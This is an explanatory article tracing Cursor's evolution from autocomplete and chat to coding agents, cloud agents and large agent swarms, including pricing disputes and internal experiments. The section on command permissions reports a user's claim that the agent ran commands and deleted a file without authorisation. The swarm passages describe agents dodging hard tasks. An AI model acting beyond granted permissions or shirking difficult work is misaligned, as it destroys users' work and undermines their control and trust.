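# Cursor's agent mode and the shift from autocomplete to coding agents

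## Autocomplete, chat and the first multi-file edits, 2023 to autumn 2024

Cursor is a program for writing and editing code, with AI language models built in. MIT News names the four founders of its maker, Anysphere, as Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger, from the MIT classes of 2021 and 2022. They had been building narrower tools, such as one for financial professionals using code notebooks, when they got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 at the end of 2022. In an October 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, Truell recalled that the jump in ability convinced them that all programming would eventually be done through such models. The first releases followed in March 2023. On 6 April 2023 Anysphere moved the product onto a modified copy of VSCodium, a build of Microsoft's VS Code editor, so that it could rely on mature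 software for ordinary text editing and work on AI features, according to Cursor's *Changelog* (2023). Truell said they didn't write a plug-in because a plug-in has little control over the editor around it. The company raised $8 million that October in a round led by OpenAI's Startup Fund, according to McKay's *Anysphere Raises $8M to Build Cursor, an AI-Powered IDE*. SpaceX has since bought the company, and the product has been called Grok Build since 30 November 2026, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

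Autocomplete, chat and agents differ in how much of the programmer's work the model does. That work includes choosing the context (the code and other text the model receives), making the edit and checking the result.

| | Who chooses the context | Who makes the edit | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The editor, automatically | The model proposes a few lines and the programmer accepts with one key | The programmer, at a glance |
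| Chat | Mostly the programmer, by naming files or asking about the project | The model drafts code and the programmer puts it in the file | The programmer, by reading and running the code |
| Agent | Mostly the model, by searching the project | The model, directly in the files | The model first, by running commands and reading errors, then the programmer |

Much of what Anysphere released before November 2024 moved a single cell of this table at a time.

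### Tab

GitHub Copilot, which came out in beta in 2021, was the first language-model product that many programmers used, including Cursor's founders. It suggested the next line or few lines as they typed. Zed, which makes a rival editor, describes the usual training task for such models as filling in the middle, in which the model receives the code before and after a gap and generates the code in between. A model trained this way can only insert text at the gap, so it cannot remove a line or change one further down.

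Autocomplete that only adds code suits new code, but programmers spend much of their time changing existing code. Anysphere's developers explained on Cursor's page about Tab that they had found themselves deleting half a line just so that Copilot would write it again. They built Tab, called Copilot++ until summer 2024, to solve this problem. They trained its model on sequences of small diffs, which record the lines removed and added in a change. With each request, the model also receives the programmer's edits from the last few minutes, and it can delete or rewrite code as well as add it.

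When a programmer adds a parameter to a function, the lines that call the function need an extra value. A model that receives only the current text has no record of the change, while Tab can use the recent edit as strong evidence of what comes next. *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, later drew the same distinction between ordinary Copilot completion, which used the current version of the code, and the new feature, which used the history of edits.

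Tab also predicts where the next edit will be. On the podcast, Asif gave the example of a change that obviously requires another edit 18 lines below. One press of the Tab key moves the cursor there and shows the edit, and a second press accepts it. Sanger said that once a programmer's intention is clear, many of the remaining keystrokes are so predictable that they carry almost no information, so the editor may as well supply them. Anysphere turned cursor prediction on by default in version 0.35, according to Cursor's *Changelog*.

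A suggestion is useful only if it arrives before the programmer has typed the change by hand. Sanger described a small model that reads a very long prompt and writes very little. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token (a word or a fragment of one). The servers store the results of processing earlier text, so they do not have to reprocess the whole prompt after each keystroke. They can also prepare the next suggestion in advance by assuming that the programmer will accept the current one. To improve the suggestions, Anysphere used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many candidates and training rewards the kinds that people prefer.

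Cursor's *New models, Copilot++ beta*, from the autumn of 2023, introduced Tab as an add-on to Copilot for paying users, with a warning not to expect too much. By version 0.20, many of the staff had stopped using any other autocomplete, as they noted with some surprise in Cursor's *Copilot++, @ previews, AI Review*. Each suggestion still covered only a few lines. Cursor's later documentation gives the range as one line above the current line to two lines below it. A person can check that much almost without stopping, which is a large part of why autocomplete needs so little trust.

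### Chat, inline edits and the apply model

For anything larger, the programmer had to write a request. They could ask questions about the code in a chat in the side panel. With the inline edit, Cmd+K, they selected lines in the file, typed an instruction, and got the rewritten lines back as a diff to accept or reject.

Choosing the context for chat was hard because early models could take in so little text. Lunnemark described an internal system, from when prompts were limited to 8,000 tokens, that gave each piece of text a priority. The line under the cursor ranked highest, each line further away ranked one lower, and the system kept whatever fitted. For questions about a whole project, Cursor searched an index. Asif reported 150,000 indexed codebases in *Our problems*, a list of research aims from October 2023. He also described a model in training that would cut 500,000 tokens of possibly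 useful material down to the best 8,000. Programmers often still had to name files themselves.

The other difficulty was getting the answer back into the file. A chat model usually writes only the new lines, with a comment in place of the unchanged code, and someone has to merge this sketch into the real file. In autumn 2023 Anysphere added a button to each code block in the chat that used a model to do the merge. Sanger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that fixed matching rules fail at this at least 40% of the time. *Instant Apply*, from the makers of Continue, another coding assistant, explains why the step matters to users. A failed inline edit leaves bad code in the editor, whereas chat lets people discuss a change first and edit the source only when they are confident in it.

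Anysphere published its main solution on 14 May 2024, according to Cursor's *Blog / research*. It splits an edit into planning and applying. A strong general model such as GPT-4o plans the change in chat. A second model, the apply model, then uses the current file, the conversation and the sketched code to write the complete new file.

Rewriting a whole file to change six lines looks wasteful. The obvious alternative is a patch that lists only the changed lines. Bind's *How Cursor AI Implemented Instant Apply*, a retelling of Anysphere's post, gives the company's reasons against it:

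- A longer output gives the model more computation in which to reach the right answer, since every token takes another pass through the network.
- Models have probably met far more complete files than patches in training.
- Standard patches depend on line numbers, and models handle those badly.

The developers also tried a search-and-replace format that avoids line numbers, and found that only Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus produced accurate diffs consistently. Zed's developers similarly found in their own work that models were poor at granular edits and good at rewriting larger chunks.

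What made full rewrites practical was a form of speculative decoding. A language model normally produces one token at a time, and each pass spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Checking many proposed tokens in one pass costs little more than producing one. In the usual version of the technique a small, quick model drafts several tokens and the large model verifies them. Anysphere needed no draft model, because most of an edited file is identical to the old file. Its method, called speculative edits, works as follows:

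1. The system offers the model a chunk of the original file as a guess at the output.
2. The model processes the chunk in parallel, and the system keeps the tokens up to the first one that differs from what the model would have written.
3. From that point the model generates the new code in the ordinary way.
4. When enough of its output matches the original again, the system goes back to offering chunks.

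This should produce the same file as a slow rewrite. Fireworks AI, which ran the model for Anysphere, reported about 1,000 tokens a second on a customised version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. That was roughly 13 times the speed of ordinary inference on Llama 3 and nine times that of Anysphere's earlier GPT-4 system. A 400-line file of perhaps 4,000 tokens would take about four seconds, compared with most of a minute for ordinary inference.

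The speed figures come from the company and its supplier, and the accuracy results come from a test that Anysphere built. The test had about 450 edits to files of under 400 lines, graded by Claude 3 Opus. The customised Llama model nearly matched Opus and beat GPT-4 Turbo. Anysphere acknowledged that the grading was somewhat biased towards Claude models. Larger files remained a problem, and the next target was 2,500 lines, according to ELab Team's *How Fast‑Apply AI Models Revolutionize Code Editing with Speculative Decoding*. Better support for the design came a year later from a competitor, when Microsoft (2025) described replacing rule-based merging in its Visual Studio editor with a model that generates the edited file. Speculative decoding had made this approach fast enough to use.

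### Early experiments with tools

Chat could now change files, but the programmer still had to run the code and report errors back to the model. Anysphere had been trying to give the model parts of this work almost from the start. According to Cursor's *Changelog* (2023), version 0.2.9, dated 4 May 2023, had an alpha feature that let the model search a project's files before answering a question. The model could therefore choose some of its own context 18 months before Cursor had an agent.

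That autumn, version 0.13 added bash mode, an experimental setting that let chat run commands in Bash, a common command language for the terminal, to help answer a question. Anysphere promised in Cursor's *Changelog* to spend more time on it if people found it useful, but the mode did not last. In the forum thread *Where is "experimental bash mode"?*, one user who missed such a tool complained of having "literally become a monkey" who copied and pasted Cursor's output. The user wanted what amounts to a coding agent, a tool that would write to the files directly, try to build the program, catch the errors, fix them and try again.

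Interpreter Mode went further by giving the model a Python notebook (an environment for running short pieces of code) through which it could act on the editor. A user in *Can someone explain interpreter mode?* worked out that replies contained Python code that ran on the user's own computer, so the model could do more or less anything there that Python could. According to Cursor's *Changelog*, Anysphere improved the mode's use of tools and its understanding of the project in version 0.27. By spring 2024 it had also added automatic execution of the code. The mode was still an experiment, but some users were very fond of it and were annoyed when it later disappeared from the chat menu without notice.

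A fourth experiment, the "shadow workspace", stayed mostly inside the company. Lunnemark described it as a hidden Cursor window in which a model could edit unsaved copies of files and read the editor's error messages without disturbing the programmer's work in the visible window. Anysphere eventually wanted the model to run the code there too. By October 2024, the company had built versions of search, command execution and error feedback, but had not yet combined them in one dependable feature.

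### The Composer panel

Cursor 0.37, released in July 2024, included a beta of Composer, a panel in which the user describes a change and the model edits several files. Composer was available to ordinary users, but it gave the model no new tools. It was off by default, so users had to turn it on in the settings before opening it with Cmd+I.

The programmer still did much of the work by hand. According to the panel's placeholder text, users entered instructions and added files with the # sign, so they could easily leave out a file they hadn't thought of. The model returned proposed edits, which the user could save, reapply, accept or reject for each file or for all of them. The panel did not run the program, so the user had to notice and describe any failure in the new code.

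Forum users liked Composer but found it confusing. In the thread *Multi-file edits*, one asked what it was for, how it differed from Cmd+K, chat and Interpreter Mode, and what nearly every button did. Another had installed it but could not think of a use for it. A third suggested splitting a large file of web routes into several, and was then delighted to discover that the panel could create files. A later poster claimed to write almost no code by hand any more and to be more productive "by orders of magnitud". This user found Composer powerful because it removed the chore of applying chat suggestions file by file, but had lost a session by closing the panel and found adding files "cumbersome". These are first impressions from enthusiasts on the company's own forum, and the productivity claim is one person's feeling. The complaints are more informative because they are specific and Anysphere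 acted on them.

Cursor's *Copilot++ Chunked Streaming (beta), Composer improvements* (2024) dates version 0.38 to 23 July. That version added a file picker and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the default model. Version 0.40 turned on the Composer panel for all paying users, and version 0.42 let them reopen old sessions after a restart, according to Cursor's *Changelog*. With that release, Anysphere also restricted Composer to changing files that the user had supplied, to stop the model from editing files it had made up, but it lifted the restriction within a few updates.

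### What the founders wanted from agents

Anysphere had named agents as a goal a year earlier. In *Our problems*, Asif proposed "constrained, in-flow agents" that would search, write and run code a few steps at a time, consulting the programmer along the way. The first version was to work on folders of a few hundred thousand tokens, and later versions on entire codebases. The same list also included edits across whole directories and a "copilot for edits", which became Tab.

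The founders sounded less enthusiastic about agents on the Lex Fridman Podcast in October 2024, weeks before Anysphere shipped its first one. Lunnemark thought agents were "not yet super useful for many things". He wanted one for well-specified bugs, such as copy and paste sometimes failing in Cursor's own chat box. He would have liked to report that bug in two sentences and come back a day later to an agent that had found the right files, reproduced the bug, fixed it and verified the fix. He did not expect agents to take over all of programming, because people often do not know what they want until they have seen a first version. For that kind of work, he preferred a system that responds instantly and lets them try again.

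Truell objected that programmers would lose control. He wanted them "in the driver's seat" and disliked the idea of building software by messaging a text box as if it were an engineering department. Good engineering, he argued, consists of a great many tiny decisions about exactly what to build and what to trade for speed or cost, and someone who delegates the whole job gives those decisions away. The argument is strongest when the request is vague. It is much weaker for Lunnemark's copy-and-paste bug, and Truell accepted that such jobs could be handed off.

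The founders had no settled answer to what Lunnemark called the verification problem. He said diffs work well for small edits but become a burden when a change is large or covers several files. Asif expected this to get worse, because smarter models would propose bigger changes, leaving people more to check. Their ideas included greying out the repetitive parts of a diff, putting files in a logical order for the reader and having a model mark likely bugs. But Sanger said that even the best models of the day, including OpenAI's o1, were very bad at finding bugs when simply asked to.

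## The agent enters the editor and becomes the default, November 2024 to September 2025

Anysphere released its first agent on 24 November 2024, in Cursor version 0.43, as an option inside the Composer panel. Cursor's *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024) described it in one line as an early version that "can pick its own context and use the terminal". Until then, Composer users had chosen the context and run terminal commands themselves.

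According to Cursor's changelog, version 0.44 let the agent read linter errors and exit codes, which gave it better evidence of whether its work was good. A linter checks code for likely mistakes without running it. An exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes, by convention 0 for success and anything else for failure. The agent also began saving its changes straight to disk, so tests could use them, and it could have a smarter apply model redo an edit that had gone wrong. The same release added Yolo Mode, which let the agent run terminal commands without asking. According to Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh*, version 0.45 also let the agent look up the programmer's own recent changes, including any made between messages.

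In version 0.46, dated 19 February 2025, Anysphere merged Chat, Composer and Agent into one interface and made Agent the default, according to Cursor's changelog. The general release followed some days later. Cursor staff explained in *V0.46 Available Now on Mac & Windows!* that a dropdown had replaced the old tabs, offering Agent, Edit for more precise changes, and Ask for questions and planning. The new default applied to new users and to existing users who updated.

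Some users could not use the agent because it needed HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol that carries web traffic, which certain company networks block. They had turned HTTP/2 off and worked without the agent. After the merge, they got the same error message in Ask and Edit too, and several went back to version 0.45. A later patch, 0.46.9, restored support for the older protocol.

### How the loop works

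A language model only produces text, so a program called the agent harness opens files and runs tests for it. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and its inputs. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, until the model replies without calling a tool. Cursor's documentation lists tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web, among others. The model can search the project for exact words or use semantic search, which finds code by its meaning using Cursor's index.

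The table follows an invented example. A programmer wants to rename a field in a shop's customer records from `email` to `contact_email`.

| Step | With the agent | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The programmer asks for the new name everywhere and for passing tests | The programmer asks for the same thing |
| Search | The model searches for the old name and finds it in `customer.py`, `signup.py`, `invoice.py` and `report.py` | The programmer searches the project and attaches four files |
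| Reading | The model opens the four files | The model receives the attached files |
| Edit | The model changes each file | The programmer applies the suggested code to each file |
| Linter feedback | The linter flags a line in `invoice.py` with the old name, and the model corrects it | The programmer notices the warning and fixes the line or pastes the warning into the chat |
| Command | The model asks to run the tests, and the programmer approves | The programmer runs the tests |
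| Exit code 1 | The model reads the failure: `report.py` looks the field up by the text "email", which the linter could not recognise as a field name | The programmer copies the error into the chat |
| Next attempt | The model changes the text and runs the tests again | The programmer applies the new suggestion and runs the tests again |
| Exit code 0 | The model reads that the tests passed | The programmer sees that the tests passed |
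| Stop | The model summarises its changes, and the programmer reviews them | The programmer decides that the job is finished and reviews the changes |

None of the agent's steps is difficult, but together they save the programmer from moving information between the model, the files and the terminal. The forum user who felt like a copying and pasting monkey was complaining about this work.

The example also works only because somebody had written a test for the report. Without one, the model would have fixed the linter error, run the remaining tests, read exit code 0 and stopped with the report still broken. Exit code 0 shows only that the tests that ran had passed, and the model itself determines when to stop.

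Anysphere kept changing how the agent edited files and planned its work. For long files, version 0.50 gave the agent a search-and-replace tool that changes only the relevant passage, so it no longer had to read the whole file. Cursor's *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit* (2025) reports that this was nearly twice as fast in a demonstration on a file from the Postgres database project. The tool moved Cursor partly away from the full-file rewriting of 2024. Anysphere released it for Anthropic's models first, which fits the company's earlier finding that only Claude 3 Opus handled such a format consistently. Version 1.2 added to-do lists, which the agent writes at the start of a longer job and updates as it works, according to Cursor's changelog.

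### Checkpoints and permission to run commands

Cursor's agent could do more damage than Tab, because a wrong terminal command can destroy work. The agent needed permission before it ran a command, but it wrote its edits to the files first and the programmer reviewed them afterwards.

Checkpoints made it reasonable to review edits late. The editor took a snapshot of the affected files before the agent made a significant change, and the user could return to any snapshot from the chat. In its 2025 documentation, Cursor advised users not to treat checkpoints as version control. The snapshots were stored on the user's computer and covered only the agent's changes. Restoring one reverted only files, so it would not bring back a database that a command had emptied.

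By default, the agent had to ask before running any terminal command. According to Cursor's security documentation, it also needed approval to change the editor's own configuration files. Cursor warned in the same documentation that the agent's new code could still run before anybody had read it, because some projects reload automatically whenever a file changes.

Auto-run spared users the tedium of approving every command. In spring 2025 they could list which commands the agent could run freely and which it could not. A reply in the forum thread *Give Cursor Full Control* added that users could not filter by file or folder, and that there was no technical limit on what the agent could edit on the file system. It recommended opening only the relevant project and committing to Git often. Version 0.46 had extended Yolo Mode to outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP),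 a common standard for such connections, and a patch soon let users turn it off for those tools.

In version 1.3, from July 2025, Anysphere removed the list of forbidden commands and kept the list of allowed ones. A list of forbidden commands is safe only if it covers every harmful command and every way of writing it, while a list of allowed commands blocks anything not on it. A user called positron, running a build dated 23 July, reported in *Executes commands without permission* that Cursor had run commands and deleted a file without authorisation. A respondent asked the user to compare the settings with the allowlist and noted that the old list was being phased out. This is one person's account, and either a misunderstood setting or a bug could explain it.

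Anysphere did not consider even the allowlist a security control, because it might be possible to bypass it. By 2026 the default had changed. According to the documentation for version 3.6 and later, Cursor runs allowed commands immediately and runs others in a sandbox (a restricted environment) where possible. A second model evaluates the rest for safety and for how well they match the user's request.

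### "Vibe coding" and the case for smaller steps

The best-known description of programming with Cursor came just before Agent became the default. On 2 February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, posted about a way of programming he called "vibe coding" (O'Toole, 2025). In the post, which Willison (2025) reproduced in full, he said tools such as Cursor's Composer with Claude Sonnet made it possible. He dictated requests, some as small as halving the padding on a sidebar, accepted every change and no longer read the diffs. The code grew beyond what he could readily understand. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away.

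Karpathy still pasted error messages into the panel himself, usually without comment. The agent loop automates that step, but he didn't mention Cursor's agent in his post. He had given up reviewing the code, a choice programmers can make in any of Cursor's modes, including the agent. He also limited his claim, calling the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", but the term "vibe coding" soon spread well beyond such projects. By September, Fortune (2025) was reporting on engineers who relied on Claude but refused to call their work vibe coding, on the grounds that people remain responsible for the code.

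Two days before Karpathy's post, the software developer Allen Pike had made the case for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete, in *The Era of Tab Continuation* (Pike, 2025). He described changing one part of a program and letting Tab make the matching changes elsewhere. He quoted Truell's hope that a programmer could tap through the next five minutes of predictable work, approving each step. Truell thought programming was unusual in this respect, but Pike argued that much office work also consists of following through on a decision already made. Someone who renames a spreadsheet column from "Average" to "Total", for example, probably wants the formula below it changed too. Pike thought this kind of help needed fast, specialised models and an interface designed for the particular product, since calling a general model on every keystroke would be too slow.

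Pike's version keeps the person present for each decision, as Truell had wanted in October. Some customers thought Anysphere was moving away from this. In an online discussion among programmers in autumn 2025, one early and enthusiastic adopter complained that limited, piece-by-piece edits had worked best, but the company kept pushing changes of hundreds of lines across dozens of files. This user had seen Cursor produce code that bypassed a login check, duplicate libraries of interface components and broken database models, and had gone back to an older editor and snippets from ChatGPT. Others in the discussion liked running several agents at once, and quite a few stayed mainly for Tab. One thread is not enough to tell which view was more common, but the critic's list is still useful because code can pass its tests and still contain login and database faults.

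Anysphere also kept improving Tab. Version 0.45 brought a model that was better at jumping to the next edit, and in May 2025 version 0.50 brought one that could suggest changes across several files. The third new model of the year, which Cursor's blog dates to 12 September, addressed the distraction of unwanted suggestions.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained that sometimes nobody could guess the programmer's next move, and that Tab should then show nothing. One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot had used one that hid any suggestion scoring under 15%. Anysphere instead trained Tab itself to hold back, using reinforcement learning on what users accepted and rejected. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the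 expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion below that point. The real reward also accounted for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

The method needs data from the current version of the model, because earlier reactions were to an older version's suggestions. Anysphere therefore released new versions throughout the day and took 1.5 to 2 hours to collect the data for each training step. It could do this because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss. These are the company's own figures, and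 people can accept code that later turns out to be wrong.

### Why charging by request stopped working

Anysphere's June 2025 price change left Tab unlimited but caused trouble with the larger models behind the agent. According to Anysphere's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the $20-a-month Pro plan had previously allowed 500 requests, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. After that, users could pay a fixed $0.04 per request, as staff recalled in Cursor's *Pricing Megathread and Q&A*, or wait in a slower queue.

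That works if requests cost roughly the same to serve. In the renaming example, a chat user might send three messages. The agent user sends one, but if the model makes one tool call at a time, it runs 14 times, once for each of 13 tool calls and once for the closing summary. Each run also has to process the conversation so far. If the first run receives 10,000 tokens and every tool result adds 2,000, the 14 runs process 322,000 tokens in total, about 32 times as many as the first run alone. Model providers discount text they have processed recently, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count, but it still grows with every step.

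Anysphere had tried to limit the cost of agent requests. In version 0.46 the agent stopped after 25 tool calls, and pressing "continue" used up another request. In May 2025 the company extended Max Mode, an existing option for the hardest jobs, to all the leading models and began charging for it by the token, while still charging for ordinary use by the request. Even so, Anysphere found that the hardest requests cost ten times as much as simple ones.

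On 16 June Anysphere moved the Pro plan from request limits to what it called compute limits. According to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, subscribers would get at least $20 of model use a month at the providers' prices. Anysphere also lifted the limit on tool calls and gave unlimited access to Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model. A new Ultra plan cost $200 a month. Customers could keep the old plan. Many did not understand the new one, and the clarification, which C# Corner's *Cursor Addresses Pricing Confusion With Apology, Refunds, and New Transparency Measures* dates to 30 June, did not help much. Users wanted to know how large the limits were, how quickly they refilled and how much they had already used.

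Anysphere apologised on 4 July. It admitted in Cursor's forum announcement that it had not communicated the changes clearly, and offered full refunds for unexpected charges since 16 June. It also clarified that "unlimited" had applied only to Tab and Auto. Gülen (2025) reported in *The $20 AI trap Cursor didn’t warn you about* that Truell acknowledged the change "came as a surprise to many of you".

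The replies were mostly angry. One customer, believing the plan was unlimited, had "carelessly" built up huge contexts and told the model to try harder whenever its code failed. That customer had never come close to running out under the visible limit of 500 requests. Another reported spending $1.50 on four responses. Several asked why they should not buy directly from the model companies. In a separate thread also titled *Clarifying Cursor Pro Pricing*, an annual subscriber objected to getting $20 of usage after paying for 500 fast requests and unlimited slow ones.

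For an average user, the fast allowance had shrunk less than these complaints suggest. Anysphere estimated that $20 covered about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The old plan's 500 requests had covered 250 to Sonnet, because each counted as two. Losing the slow queue and a predictable bill mattered more. The customer who paid $1.50 for four responses spent about 37 cents on each, four times the average implied by Anysphere's estimate. Version 1.4 later added usage figures to the chat panel, as many in the threads had asked.

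Willison suspected that Anysphere had been losing money on its more skilled users, who got a great deal of work out of each request. He thought investors might soon stop paying for part of everyone's tokens. He also expected the $200 plans to tie people to one product, because Anthropic sold its own coding agent, Claude Code, on the same terms and few engineers could justify paying for both.

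## Agents in parallel and in the cloud, May 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025, a month before the price change, Anysphere previewed a background agent in Cursor 0.50. The agent worked on a remote machine with its own copy of the project, so it could keep working after the programmer shut the laptop. Anysphere launched it more widely in June. Anysphere renamed it the cloud agent that October, according to Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*.

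### An agent on its own machine

A cloud agent goes through the same loop as the agent in the editor, but nobody is watching. A programmer at the editor can approve a command, notice that the model has opened the wrong file or answer a question. A cloud agent that stopped for approval before every command would spend most of its time waiting, so it runs them without asking. This is less dangerous on a machine that holds only a copy of the project, but some danger remains because users can give the agent passwords and other secrets that it needs to reach outside systems. When the agent finishes, the user usually gets a pull request, a proposed set of changes to review before merging.

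Early cloud agents could read and write code but often could not run it. Two of the product's developers said in *Cursor's Third Era*, a Latent Space podcast interview from early 2026, that the remote machines typically lacked the software a project needed. One said that a person would do very badly under those conditions. Anysphere's own staff had used cloud agents for small changes to wording.

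A redesign in early 2026 let the agent set up the project and operate a full desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks. The agent now tests all but the simplest changes and often returns a video of the result. The user can take over the remote desktop and try the new feature by hand. In one demonstration, the agent fixed a bug in which Cursor's website still sent images that a user had removed from a prompt. It recorded the bug before the fix, then recorded the same steps afterward with only the right image attached. The developers said they might merge a fix like this in 90 seconds. This is close to what Lunnemark wanted from an agent in October 2024.

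The developers said the video was an easier starting point for review but no substitute for reading the code. A video can show that a button works, but not that the code behind it skips a login check, the kind of fault that had driven one early adopter away from Cursor.

### Cursor 2.0 and the Composer model

On 29 October 2025 Anysphere released Cursor 2.0, with an interface designed around agents instead of files. A sidebar listed the user's agents and their plans. Anysphere also removed many of the menu items for attaching context, such as linter errors and recent changes, because the agent could now find these itself. Two years earlier, choosing the context had been one of the programmer's main jobs in chat.

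Users could now give a single prompt to as many as eight agents. Each worked either on a remote machine or in a git worktree, a separate working folder attached to the same repository. Two agents editing `invoice.py` in one folder could overwrite each other's text, and a half-finished change by one could break the other's tests. With worktrees, each agent has its own copy of `invoice.py`, and any conflict appears only when somebody merges the results. Eight attempts at the same task usually don't need merging, since the user keeps one and discards the rest.

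Cursor's announcement of the release reported that picking the best of several models' attempts significantly improved the result, especially on harder tasks. Simple arithmetic shows why it might. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is then:

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

The real gain is smaller, because models trained on similar material tend to fail on the same problems. The user also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. The developers on Latent Space said comparing four models was horrible when each returned a diff of perhaps 700 lines. They compared models much more often once they could watch four 20-second videos instead.

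Cursor 2.0 also introduced Composer, Anysphere's first coding model of its own, which shares only its name with the Composer panel. Anysphere trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using the kinds of tools it would later use in Cursor, including code editing and semantic search across a whole project. Cursor described it as four times faster than similarly intelligent models, finishing most turns in under 30 seconds. Having its own model could also ease the cost problem behind the June price change, since Anysphere would not have to buy every token from a competitor.

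Simon Willison noticed that Anysphere had not disclosed which model it had started from when it trained Composer. Reinforcement learning normally begins with a model that can already write code, so outsiders could not tell how much of Composer's ability came from Anysphere's training. The company later disclosed that Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 build on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, too late to have been the basis of the first Composer, so that version's starting model is still unknown.

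According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an analysis of Composer 2.5, Anysphere combined the strengths of its model and its harness by fine-tuning Composer inside that harness. A company that only rents its models cannot do this to the same degree. People now often say that the harness is becoming as important as the model, but this treats the two as separate.

### A browser and a database

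Getting hundreds of agents to build different parts of one program is much harder than running eight agents on one prompt to get eight versions of the same thing. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Anysphere's attempts, which included building a web browser called FastRender from scratch in January 2026.

In the first design the agents were equals. Each looked at a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did the work of two or three. Anysphere then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem as a whole.

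What worked better was a hierarchy with three roles:

- **Planners** explored the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas.
- **Workers** each completed one task and submitted the changes, without coordinating with other workers.
- **A judge** decided at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue, and the next cycle began afresh.

Anysphere also tried using an agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it slowed everything down and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

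The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The resulting browser, FastRender, could display web pages, which impressed people who knew how hard that is. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a commentary with the same title as Lin's article, Willison (2026) recalled his recent forecast that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. FastRender was not yet a full browser. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed thought it was better than anything earlier models could have produced, but "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) later conceded that it "fell far short of polished software".

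A less famous experiment from the same article is closer to what customers do. Agents worked unattended for over three weeks to move Cursor's own code from one interface framework, Solid, to another, React, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks but, in Lin's words, "still needs careful review". Reviewing a change of that size could take people a long time.

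In July 2026 Anysphere published a more controlled test. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. They received 835 pages of SQLite's documentation but not its source code or the tests Anysphere would use to grade them. Lin compared the old swarm (Anysphere's word for a large group of agents) with a redesigned one, giving both the same models and a four-hour limit.

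Both swarms had planners and workers. Lin says this split helps because an agent working alone must keep both the overall goal and the current detail in its context, and tends to lose one of them. The old swarm's worst failure was what Anysphere calls split-brain design, in which two planners unaware of each other build the same thing in different ways. The new swarm had better coordination and its own version control system, since Git could not keep up with so many agents.

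| Measure | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed by the four-hour limit, across four model combinations | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages, Grok 4.5 | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 planning | 64,305 | 9,908 |
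| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 planning | 19,013 | 4,645 |

Given more time, every combination in the new swarm passed the whole test suite. With Fable 5 as the planner, the old swarm eventually did too, but it needed more than six times as much code. A customer who looked only at test results would have thought the two databases equally good, though the larger one would be far harder to maintain. In January, Lin had reported hundreds of workers sharing one branch of the browser project "with minimal conflicts", but on SQLite with Grok 4.5, the old swarm produced so many conflicts that Anysphere had to pause it.

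Cost varied more than quality. Using GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, while using Opus 4.8 to plan and Composer 2.5 for the workers cost $1,339. Planning cost about $1,190 with GPT-5.5 and $930 with Opus, so nearly all the saving came from the workers, which cost $9,373 with GPT-5.5 and $411 with Composer. Planning with Fable 5 cost slightly less than with Opus, but its workers used several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost substantially more.

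The new swarm did better with all four combinations, so its advantage was unlikely to be luck. The test is weaker evidence that agents can build any large program, because SQLite's source code has been public for more than 20 years and was very probably in the models' training data. SQLite's documentation is also unusually complete. Lin expected that the scarce resource in software engineering would become the right description of what people want. But if people need to see a first version before they know what they want, as Lunnemark had argued, nobody can write the 835 pages in advance. Lin also acknowledged that Anysphere had given only an "initial glance" to the one database it made public.

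### The "third era" and what its figures count

Between these two experiments, on 26 February 2026, Truell published an essay on what he called the third era of software development. The first era was Tab, and the second was agents that work while the programmer follows along. In the third, people define a problem, assign fleets of cloud agents to it and review their work. Truell thought the second era might last less than a year.

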